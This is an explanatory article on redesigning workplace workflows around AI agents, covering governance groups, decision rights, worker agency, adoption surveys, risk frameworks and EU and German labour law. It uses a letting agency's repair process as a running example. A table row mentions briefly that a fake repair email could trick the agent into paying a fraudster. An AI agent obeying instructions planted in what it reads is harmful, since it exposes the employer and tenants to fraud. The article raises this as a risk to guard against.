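# Responsible AI adoption at work: redesigning workflows, governing the change and protecting worker agency

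## What it means to redesign work around AI responsibly

Responsible AI adoption at work means bringing artificial intelligence into an organisation's operations while keeping the results safe, lawful and fair, including for workers. When chatbots first reached offices, adoption mostly meant giving staff a tool. Some employers are now trying to redesign the work itself around what AI can do.

A clerk at a letting agency, for example, handles tenants' repair requests. She reads the email, rings the tenant, decides how urgent the leak is, picks a plumber and chases the invoice. If the agency gives her a chatbot, she may write her replies faster, but she still makes the same decisions. If the agency instead rebuilds the process, software reads the email, asks the tenant for a photograph, ranks the job, books the plumber and pays the bill, and the clerk sees only the cases it flags. The agency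 can probably handle far more repairs this way. But the clerk no longer picks the plumber, she rarely speaks to a tenant, and if the software ranks a dangerous leak as routine, she may never hear of it. Whether the change is good depends on choices that people at the agency made, or neglected to make, before the software went live.

### The basic terms

The agency's *workflow* is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs and decisions that gets a leak repaired. The software in the rebuilt version is an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. Published definitions differ a little. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked about systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The Conference Board's *A Framework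 for Agentic AI and Work Redesign*, published in August, adds that an agent acts "within specified controls" and may recommend an action instead of taking it. This describes well-run agents more than agents in general.

*Automation* hands a task to AI, while *augmentation* uses AI to help a person do the task better and keep control of it. The line between them can be hard to see in practice. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) draws it at whether a person checks the AI's output. The paper's economic model breaks production into steps. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, a person uses AI and reviews its output. In an automated step, AI does the work and nobody reviews it. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She does the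 first and last steps by hand. AI does the middle three in a single run, called a chain, and she reviews only the draft report. The drafting is therefore augmented, while the fetching and the analysis are automated, even though all three may feel to her like one request to an assistant.

The data scientist checks once per chain, however long it is, so adding a step creates no extra checking. Firms therefore have a reason to automate some steps that a person would do better, to avoid a human checkpoint in the middle. This makes the work less reliable. For example, if AI gets each of three steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain comes out right about 86% of the time. Demirer and colleagues' evidence fits the model. The steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and AI does a given step more often in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps. But the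 paper is stronger on the incentive than on what employers actually do. A language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, without anyone observing people at work, and two of the five economists are at Microsoft, which sells AI.

The letting agency's two options correspond to the short run and the long run in the same economic model. In the short run, job boundaries stay fixed and AI speeds up tasks within them. In the long run, firms redesign jobs, the skills they require and the use of AI together. An employer can describe either option as augmentation, but checking six conditions as part of mapping the workflow can help show whether the people in it really keep control.

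A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make, approve or overturn a decision. The clerk used to hold the decision right over plumbers. After the rebuild, her manager may hold it, the software supplier may in effect hold it through a default setting, or nobody may know who holds it. Such confusion seems to be common. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey in which 37% of leaders said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

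A *target state* is the written description of how a workflow should run after the redesign, including what people will do in it. Employers have a lot of freedom in deciding what those people will do. The Conference Board contrasts two companies. At Ingka Group, the largest operator of IKEA stores, an AI assistant took over nearly half of routine customer contacts, and the company retrained 8,500 customer-service workers for a paid design business. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, combined an explicit mandate to use AI with a 14% cut to its workforce. The gains from a redesign can go to investors as lower costs, to customers as better service or to employees as a lighter workload. The Conference Board advises employers to decide how to divide the gains before deployment and announce the decision. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't require employers to consult workers.

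### Worker agency

*Worker agency* means a worker's real control over how the job gets done, together with a real say in decisions that change it. To test a redesign against that idea, it helps to take it in three parts:

- **Control over one's own tasks.** Can the worker choose the method, the order and the pace, and decide when AI is the wrong tool?
- **Influence on the redesign.** Can workers, or people who represent them, change the target state before the employer settles it?
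- **The ability to contest or override an AI output.** Does a worker who thinks the AI is wrong have the authority, the time and the information to stop it, without paying for it later?

A redesign can do well on one part and badly on another. The clerk might have a button that cancels any booking but have had no say in the process that introduced it. Or she might have sat on the design committee and helped create a job with almost no discretion.

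Part of the idea of responsible redesign comes from research on job autonomy. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham named autonomy, the freedom to decide when and how to do one's work, as one of five core characteristics of a motivating job. The sociologist Robert Karasek found in American and Swedish survey data that heavy demands were associated with the most mental strain among workers who had little say in how to meet them.

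The second part owes more to older research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described how mechanisation had changed work in British mines. Small groups of miners had organised the work on their own stretch of the coal face, but the new method divided it into single repetitive tasks spread over separate shifts. Cooperation and output both suffered. The sociotechnical school grew from this research. It holds that an organisation should design its technology and its social arrangements together, because improving the technology alone can make the whole organisation work worse. In the 1970s a Norwegian metalworkers' union applied a similar idea to computers, working with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could influence the systems being introduced in their plants. The right to contest an output became pressing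 later, when software began making judgements that supervisors or workers used to make.

### Why responsible AI programmes looked outward first

A *responsible AI programme* is the set of policies, people and procedures an organisation uses to try to keep its use of AI safe, lawful and fair. These programmes developed in the late 2010s, largely at technology companies, in response to harms that fell mostly on people outside those companies. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women in up to about a third of cases, but almost never made this error with lighter-skinned men. Google and Microsoft both published AI principles that year that emphasised fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. The procedures that followed, such as bias tests, privacy reviews and launch approvals, examine a product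 before it reaches users.

These review processes are poorly suited to an employer's own staff. A system can pass a bias test, which checks whether it treats groups of people differently, and still remove all the judgement from somebody's job. Launch reviews can also miss the harm because a job usually gets worse gradually, after the review is over. The division of labour inside companies probably matters as much, because engineers and lawyers run the AI reviews, human resources or line managers design the jobs, and neither side has much reason to look at the other's files.

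Tinkoff and colleagues list fifteen AI-related risks that companies might be working to reduce, from inaccuracy and cyberattack to political stability. Only one, labour displacement, refers to the workforce. The list omits loss of skill, loss of discretion and heavier workloads.

### How far practice has got by late 2026

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question and with who answers it. The polling company Gallup, which also sells advice on AI adoption, surveys random samples of American workers from its standing panel. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In the same survey, 49% said that their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup's commentary reports this as 49% of organisations, which does not follow, because large employers are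 more likely to adopt AI and also employ more of the people in the sample. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) also reports that one in five employees did not know in the second quarter whether their organisation had adopted AI.

In McKinsey's international survey, nearly nine in ten respondents say that their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere. Official statistics, whose publishers have no product to sell, are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use among American businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18% from the same survey, based on some 117,000 responding businesses and a response rate of around 10%. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises that share to 32%. *Monitoring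 AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds a similar split for late 2025, with about 18% of firms using AI and about 41% of individuals using generative AI for work.

Most workplace AI use still consists of helping workers with existing tasks. Among firms that use AI, Bonney and colleagues find that 66% use it only to augment tasks, and of those that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. Gallup reports from May 2026 that 65% of employees in AI-adopting organisations see a positive effect on productivity, while 14% strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation gets work done. The share who have seen some real change must be larger, since the 14% includes only those who strongly agree. Employees report disruption more often than transformation. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*,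 which drew on 23,717 employees in February, Kemp (2026) finds that 27% of those in AI-adopting organisations reported large disruptive changes at their workplace over the past year, against 17% elsewhere. By August, only 26% of all employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

Large companies have gone further, according to their leaders. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025.

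McKinsey's explanation is that too few companies redesign their workflows. It classes 6% of respondents as high performers because they credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The explanation may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The high-performing group is 92 people, each respondent judged both the redesign and the profit, and McKinsey sells help with workflow redesign. Companies that are already doing well also have more money to spend on redesign.

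The survey has another weakness that bears more directly on workers. Of the roughly 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI, 44% were top executives and 13% were individual contributors (staff who manage nobody). About 47% of individual contributors and middle managers reported at least one strain from AI, such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

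Counts of how many companies have redesigned jobs are harder to reconcile. *Companies Haven't Redesigned Jobs Around AI Yet* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a finding by Deloitte, another consultancy with services to sell, that 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, finds job redesign at more than 80% of organisations where AI is "strategically embedded". These figures can both be true if only a small group of leading organisations has embedded AI in this way.

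More companies seem to intend to redesign work around AI than have planned for it. For its November report, The Conference Board, a nonprofit whose members are businesses, surveyed 775 international leaders and interviewed 35 people. *Just 1 in 10 employers factor AI's impact into workforce plans* (Hines, 2026) reports that 70% of the leaders counted redesigning jobs, tasks or workflows among their most significant AI-related workforce actions. Yet only 11% had built AI into workforce and financial plans across the enterprise, according to The Conference Board's *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026). Another 35% had done so for some functions or regions, 34% were still discussing it and 13% had not begun to assess it. In *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (Mitchell, 2026), Conference Board researcher Matt Rosenbaum says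 that counting automatable tasks is a poor guide to staffing because removing one task can create new responsibilities elsewhere. Forecasts of job cuts have been poor so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

Research offers employers little firm guidance on how to redesign work around AI responsibly. On whether adopting AI requires organisational change, the MIT labour economist David Autor writes in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), "We know almost nothing about this so far", though he adds that earlier technologies did require it. The adoption figures don't measure any of the three parts of worker agency, but other surveys do find a voice gap between the influence workers have and the influence they think they should have.

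### The steps of a redesign

A responsible redesign involves roughly the following steps, though their order is partly for convenience. If workers first hear of a redesign at step four, for example, most of what they might have influenced will already be settled.

1. Set up the group that decides, and write down who holds which decision rights.
2. Find out what the law requires before AI changes people's work.
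3. Map the present workflow as people really carry it out, divide it between people and AI, and write the target state.
4. Bring workers into those decisions while they are still open.
5. Design the human review of AI output so that reviewers can catch errors and act on them.
6. Run a pilot and count all the costs, including the hours people spend checking and repairing what the AI produces.
7. Protect skills, entry-level jobs and the workers whose tasks disappear.
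8. Set limits on how the employer monitors workers and measures their use of AI.
9. Go back to the workers and find out how much control and how much say they ended up with.

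## Setting up the group that decides

No single department at the letting agency knows enough to judge the rebuilt repairs process. The repairs manager knows how many calls the office misses, but probably not what the software supplier does with tenants' photographs. The IT manager can find that out, but has never had to guess from a phone call whether a tenant's ceiling is about to collapse. If either of them decides alone, the agency will get a process that suits one department, and the others will find the problems after launch.

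In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe the problem from the engineers' side. They have built AI agents for several organisations, and they report that formal documents rarely record informal rules, exceptions and judgement, and that engineers typically have no direct access to this knowledge. Agents built without it "behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real-world conditions". Bandara and colleagues also list unclear ownership of AI workflows among the common obstacles. Their evidence is their own experience, and some of them work for firms that sell AI services, but their point about ownership fits the confusion that the Conference Board found among leaders.

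### What each discipline contributes

| Discipline | What it knows | What the agency could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Volumes, deadlines and exceptions | The best plumbers ignore bookings that arrive without a phone call |
| IT and security | What the agent can read, change and pay for, and how to switch it off | A fake repair email tricks the agent into paying a fraudster |
| Legal and privacy | Which duties apply, and who is liable under the contract | The supplier keeps photographs of tenants' homes |
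| Human resources | Job content, pay grades, training and staffing | The clerks lose the duties that justify their grade |
| Health and safety | Physical hazards, workload and stress | The clerks now spend all day on emergencies and angry callers |
| Finance | The full cost, and where the savings go | The budget covers the licence but not the hours of checking |
| The people who do the work | Unwritten rules, and which parts of the job are worth keeping | Tenants who report "a small drip" often have a serious leak |

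Managers can't easily represent the people in the last row. In McKinsey's survey, the more senior managers were, the less strain from AI they reported, so a group of executives will tend to underestimate the problem. Clerks who join the group need paid time to take part and the papers in advance, or they will mostly listen.

A group can cover the seven disciplines with fewer than seven people. At an agency with thirty staff, the owner, the office manager, an outside IT contractor, a solicitor on call and two clerks could cover all of them.

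### One proposal from form to review

The agency's owner signs a *charter* before anyone makes a proposal. It names the group's members, gives the group the power to refuse proposals, and requires managers to bring proposals to the group before signing a contract. It also covers AI features that suppliers add to software the agency already uses, since these can otherwise arrive in an update without anyone deciding to adopt them. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines such features to the supplier's own software by default, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

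The repairs manager then fills in an *intake form*, which covers the present process, the data, the cost, what the clerks would do afterwards and which of them she has consulted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations also identify whether an application will "support or replace human decision making". She answers that it would replace the decisions about how urgent the leak is, which plumber goes and whether the bill is right. The form then becomes an entry in the agency's inventory of AI systems. In the Playbook that accompanies its risk framework, NIST recommends keeping such an inventory and making a named person or team responsible for it.

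Next the group sorts the proposal by risk. For example, in one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, scored every type of IT request from its own staff on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, although a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes.

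By these three questions, checking a routine bill is fairly low risk, choosing a plumber is moderate, and ranking a leak is high, because nobody can undo a collapsed ceiling. But the questions all concern the agent's mistakes, and an agent that made none could still leave the clerk with nothing to decide. The agency therefore adds a fourth question about how much the proposal changes somebody's job. If the change is large, the proposal goes to the full group even when the software looks harmless.

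The charter also assigns four decision rights:

- The repairs manager, or any other employee, can **propose** a use of AI.
- The group can **approve** it, refuse it or attach conditions.
- Any clerk can **stop** a single booking, and the IT manager or the safety lead can switch off the whole system without asking first.
- The operations director **answers for harm**.

The person held responsible for harm needs enough authority to prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people take the blame for a system they barely control. A clerk who sees only the cases the software flags would be in that position if the software missed a dangerous leak. NIST suggests that organisations record who will receive concerns about an AI system and whether that person has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI".

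IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided responsibility for an agent system that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use it review and approve each draft. These roles are clearer than those at most companies, but the published division doesn't name anyone who can switch the system off. The AI Factory also monitors the system it built, whereas NIST recommends separating the management of development from that of testing.

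The group needs a timetable. If decisions take too long, managers will buy tools before asking for approval, and employees will turn to shadow use (using tools the employer hasn't approved). The agency allows five working days for low-risk proposals and thirty for high-risk ones. If the group misses its deadline, only low-risk proposals go ahead.

In this case the group lets the agent check and pay routine bills up to a fixed limit. The agent may suggest a plumber, but a clerk confirms the choice. The group doesn't let the agent classify a leak as routine unless a clerk has read the email. This reduces the saving the repairs manager expected, and she can *appeal* to the owner.

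The clerks can appeal too. Two weeks after launch, they find that the software closes any request a tenant sends without a photograph, and they ask the group to remove the rule. If only proposers could appeal, the agency could correct wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. NIST's Playbook recommends giving affected people a way to contest outcomes and supporting staff in raising concerns without fear of reprisal.

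Finally, the approval expires after twelve weeks unless the group renews it. To renew it, somebody has to make the case for keeping the system, using evidence from the clerks as well as the supplier's figures. Without an expiry date, a review after launch is easy to postpone because the people who would organise it are usually busy with the next project.

### What the main frameworks cover

An employer could follow NIST's, ISO's or Singapore's framework closely and still have no ordinary employee in the group.

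NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out what organisations should do under it. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, the organisation documents roles and lines of communication, and a team with varied disciplines and experience informs the decisions. The organisation also collects feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. After studying the context, it makes an initial "go/no-go decision" and may decide not to use AI at all.

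NIST's guidance discusses employees mainly as people to train and hear from. The Playbook encourages those who manage AI risk to work with human resources, but its list of positions that need defined roles, which includes the board and procurement, omits human resources, health and safety, and staff representatives.

Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order matters for who sits in the group because NIST's recommendations to use a varied team and to define who oversees AI systems are both in a category titled "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST could keep both under another title, and an employer has good practical reasons to follow them either way.

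ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and unlike NIST's framework, it offers certification. European standards bodies adopted its text in 2026, and the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) applies to organisations of any size. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that top management must adopt an AI policy and define roles, responsibilities and authorities. The organisation must also understand the needs of "interested parties". These can include employees, but the employer largely decides how to act on their needs. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, also describes a control that staff could use, a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system.

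Certification gives managers a reason to keep their paperwork in order. BSI, which sells certification, promotes the standard as a way to define decision rights and fix oversight that is "fragmented across functions". A certificate can show that a company has a system for making decisions, but clerks may have no authority under that system, even if it clearly defines who can decide what.

Singapore's framework is the newest of the four and the most specific about agents. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework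 For Agentic AI*.

IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide responsibility among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Leaders decide what agents may be used for. Users, who include employees, should behave responsibly, attend training, comply with policies and report bugs. None of these duties gives employees a say in whether an agent belongs in the workflow. IMDA's list of risk factors includes sensitive data, reversibility, autonomy and complexity, but not the effect on jobs. IMDA does warn that staff can lose basic skills, and it recommends letting users set their own approval thresholds where appropriate. This would give the clerk some control over her own tasks, but no influence on the redesign.

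Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies helped found, starts with employees instead. It published its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity in 2023 and was still building on them in June 2026. Partnership on AI's *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* states the Guidelines' core principle, that "centering worker voice" is essential if AI is to benefit both employees and employers. No auditor certifies companies against the Guidelines, and no regulator enforces them. An employer could sensibly take its goal from Partnership on AI and its procedures from the other three.

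### Central, federated or joint

A large employer also has to choose how to organise the group. A *central board* decides for the whole company. In a *federated* model, each business unit decides most cases under common rules and passes the difficult ones up. A *joint labour-management body* divides the seats between managers and workers' representatives, usually from a union or works council. One example is the joint task force at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider. Little research compares the three for AI decisions, so the table is based more on how each is designed than on how it has performed.

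| | Central board | Federated model | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow once proposals queue up | Fast for routine cases | Probably slowest at first, perhaps with fewer disputes later |
| Expertise | Strong on law and security, weak on local work | Strong on local work, uneven on law and security | Strong on how people do the work, may need technical advisers |
| Consistency | High | Depends on the common rules | High wherever one agreement covers everybody |
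| Independence | Independent of the business unit, but not of senior management | Low, because a unit judges its own proposals | Highest, if members can vote without risking their jobs |

The models can be combined. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do on their own. The lowest levels get a light review, the middle ones go through an established impact assessment, and the highest go to specialists for further review and testing. A similar arrangement could send proposals that greatly change people's jobs to a joint body and leave the rest to the business units. Independence matters most for the large changes, because managers may benefit while other people lose the interesting part of their work. This arrangement would give managers a reason to describe large changes as small ones, so somebody outside the business unit should sort the proposals.

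### What IBM and EXL did

In June 2026, Partnership on AI published case studies of IBM and EXL, two companies that tried to bring employees into AI governance. EXL is a data and AI company with more than 65,000 employees. Both companies joined a 2025 programme in which senior human resources and technology leaders met monthly. Partnership on AI ran the programme with Provoc, a consultancy, and Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose (CECP), a business coalition.

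IBM's AI ethics work began in 2015, when the researcher Francesca Rossi convened 40 colleagues, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. A vice president for human resources technology at the company led interviews about how employees wanted to use AI in their jobs. Partnership on AI's *How IBM’s Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback* describes the interviewees as "a select group". Its main lesson is that employees share their views when leaders show that they are open to hearing them. This seems plausible, but people who agree to an interview with a vice president may already feel comfortable speaking up.

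EXL surveyed 5,500 employees, about one in twelve of its workforce, on their experience of its AI rules. Partnership on AI's *How EXL integrated employee feedback into its AI governance framework* reports a high response rate and concludes that clear, easily navigated rules improve both compliance and innovation. The summary doesn't compare the results with an earlier period or another company, so it's hard to tell whether clear rules made people comply or people who already complied found the rules clear.

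Both studies rest largely on interviews with company leaders. Partnership on AI interviewed two at each company, including IBM's director of AI governance and EXL's assistant general counsel, who had reasons to present their programmes well. The summaries credit EXL with acting on feedback about its governance process, but they mention no AI deployment that employees stopped or changed. EXL's assistant general counsel, quoted by CECP, said the programme had given the company "validation" for its existing work and "an additional change management tool", a term that often means helping people accept a decision someone else has made.

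The programme's partners also published a scorecard, described in CECP's *AI Employee Voice Scorecard Press Release* (2025). Companies use it to score themselves in five areas, including employee inclusion, employee safety and the design of feedback. The scorecard would probably be more informative if employees filled it in separately and the company published both scores.

### How these groups fail

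There is little recent research on how AI committees behave inside ordinary employers. Older evidence comes mostly from technology companies. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues reported that people responsible for AI ethics at such companies struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on, and they often took a personal risk when they raised a problem. A human resources manager who wants to delay a popular AI project may well face similar difficulties.

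A common failure is that the group reviews a system only after the agency has bought it. Once the agency has signed a three-year contract, rejecting the system means admitting that it wasted the money, so the group will probably discuss training instead of whether to use the system. This failure is easy to detect because the contract is dated earlier than the intake form.

Other groups review plans in time but have no power to reject them. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a pilot of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway, and nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so the resignations had more effect than the vote. The board members were outside advisers who could resign without losing their livelihoods, which employees who object to a redesign usually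 can't do.

A group that has never refused a proposal or sent one back may be in this position, or it may have managers who prepare their proposals well. Checking whether proposals change between the form and the launch helps to tell which.

A group can also have formal authority but no budget. It might approve the repairs system on condition that a clerk reads every email about a leak, but unless somebody pays for those hours, the clerk will have to skim. One sign of this problem is that nobody has carried out the group's conditions by the time of the review. The simplest remedy is to include a finance manager who can add the cost to the project before approval, when it might still change the decision.

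Finally, the group may include no workers. The Kyndryl Institute, part of an IT services company, reports that a recurring theme in 51 interviews at 15 companies was that many employees felt excluded from important conversations about AI. The minutes of a group without workers contain managers' predictions of how staff will react, but no reports of what staff have said. Adding one employee helps only a little if she is outnumbered ten to one, her manager chairs the meeting and confidentiality rules stop her from consulting her colleagues. Two or more representatives, chosen by the workforce and allowed to discuss proposals with the people affected, would have a better chance of changing those proposals.

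## What the law requires before AI changes people's work

The letting agency's clerks have seats in the group because the owner chose to offer them, but in some countries the law gives employees a say whatever the owner prefers. As of 6 December 2026, that say comes mostly from older laws on works councils, unions, data protection and safety. The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI at work. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

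Many of these laws apply mainly to software that evaluates or monitors people. A redesign can therefore remove most of the decisions from a clerk's job and trigger few legal duties if the software evaluates only leaks, not people.

| Duty in the EU | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI that infers workers' emotions (AI Act, Article 5) | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Data protection impact assessment and limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Articles 35 and 22) | In force since May 2018 |
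| Consultation on the safety effects of new technology (Directive 89/391) | In force through national laws |
| Support for employees' AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | In force, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Information and human review for platform workers (Platform Work Directive) | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight, logs and notice to workers for high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 26) | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
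| General rules on algorithmic management (Quality Jobs Act) | Not law |

### Classifying the system

An employer first checks that the system is legal. The AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the digital rights nonprofit CDT (2025), official guidelines extend the ban to job applicants and interpret the exceptions narrowly. The ban does not cover software that detects pain or fatigue.

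The employer then works out whether the system is "high-risk". At work, this category covers AI intended for recruiting people, deciding their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating them, or allocating tasks based on their individual behaviour or traits. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that it includes systems used on freelancers and other self-employed people.

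The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help classify difficult cases. In one example, a retailer's scheduling software ranks workers on punctuality, customer ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives the most important shifts to the highest ranked. The software is high-risk, partly because it affects pay. A law firm's system that assigns work according to associates' billing hours and responsiveness to emails is also high-risk. But a tool that shows couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk, as long as they can ignore it without penalty and the platform keeps no record of who did.

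Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be classified as high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a manager makes the final call. The exceptions are for minor tasks, such as scheduling interviews or tidying the language of a manager's finished appraisal.

The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which publishes compliance advice, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

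If the letting agency were in Dublin, its software for ranking leaks probably wouldn't be high-risk under the Act's employment heading, because it doesn't evaluate the clerk. It might well be high-risk if it also ranked plumbers by their past ratings, since the Commission's examples include an online platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers. The plumbers could then have a right under the Act to know about the system, but the clerk would not, even though the clerk's job changes far more.

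A manager can also create a high-risk system by accident. If she uses a general-purpose assistant to rank her team for promotion, her employer may become the system's *provider*, the organisation legally responsible for its design. A provider has much heavier duties than a *deployer*, which only uses the system. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original supplier does not have to help with those duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

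### Assessing its effects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers most AI that handles information about workers. An employer must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures against them. Article 35 also requires the employer to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives the employer some discretion over whether to consult them.

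Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as dismissal. An employer can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the worker explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the worker obtain human review, give their side and contest the decision.

Employers can try to stay outside Article 22 by having a manager approve each decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning probably applies where a manager almost always accepts the software's ranking of her staff.

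Data protection law does not address much of what makes a job better or worse. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with the law and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair schedules. They want stronger regulation, but their point holds even if one disagrees with that remedy.

The EU's 1989 health and safety directive (89/391) requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety and health consequences of new technologies when planning and introducing them. This duty applies to companies of any size, whether or not the software evaluates anyone. If the clerk would spend all day on emergencies and angry callers, her employer should discuss the stress with her before launch.

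From December 2027, public bodies and a few kinds of private deployer will also have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Most private employers won't have to, and those that do can reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

### Informing, consulting and obtaining consent

A right to be *informed* means the employer must tell workers or their representatives what it plans. A right to be *consulted* means it must also hear their views before it decides, although it can then ignore them. If representatives have a right to *withhold consent*, the employer can't proceed until they agree or a body with the power to overrule them has done so.

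A German works council, which employees elect, has all three rights at different stages. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform the council of planned AI in good time, and to discuss the effects on people's work early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026) warns that some duties to inform the council can arise before a company has licensed the software. Section 80 entitles the council to the relevant documents throughout the project and to an expert at the employer's expense.

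The right to withhold consent comes mainly from section 87(1) no. 6, which covers technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, whether or not the employer intends to monitor anyone. Freshfields, a law firm that advises employers, concludes that the provision covers virtually any use of AI and that reaching agreement takes a few weeks to several months.

The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to block an employer's policy that let staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. If the council refuses a change and the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can impose a decision that takes the place of an agreement.

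An employer that skips this step may have to switch the system off. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the works council can ask a court to suspend software already in use, and the court may decide that employees never had to follow instructions based on the software.

German law protects workers from surveillance better than from losing discretion. If the clerk were in Hamburg and lost the choice of plumber, the works council could hold up the software because it logs what she does. Losing that choice wouldn't by itself give the council a right to refuse. Freshfields explains that handing decisions to AI, and having employees take instructions from it, can count as a "change in operations" under section 111 even without job cuts. The employer must then negotiate over whether, when and how to make the change, but the council can't force an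 agreement on those points. It can force a *social plan*, which compensates employees for their economic losses. A council may also use its power over the software to bargain about the job.

Employees have these rights only where they have elected a works council, and most small German firms don't have one. The rules may also change. Covington reported in July that the governing coalition wanted to speed up the introduction of AI and expected employers' associations and unions to develop proposals.

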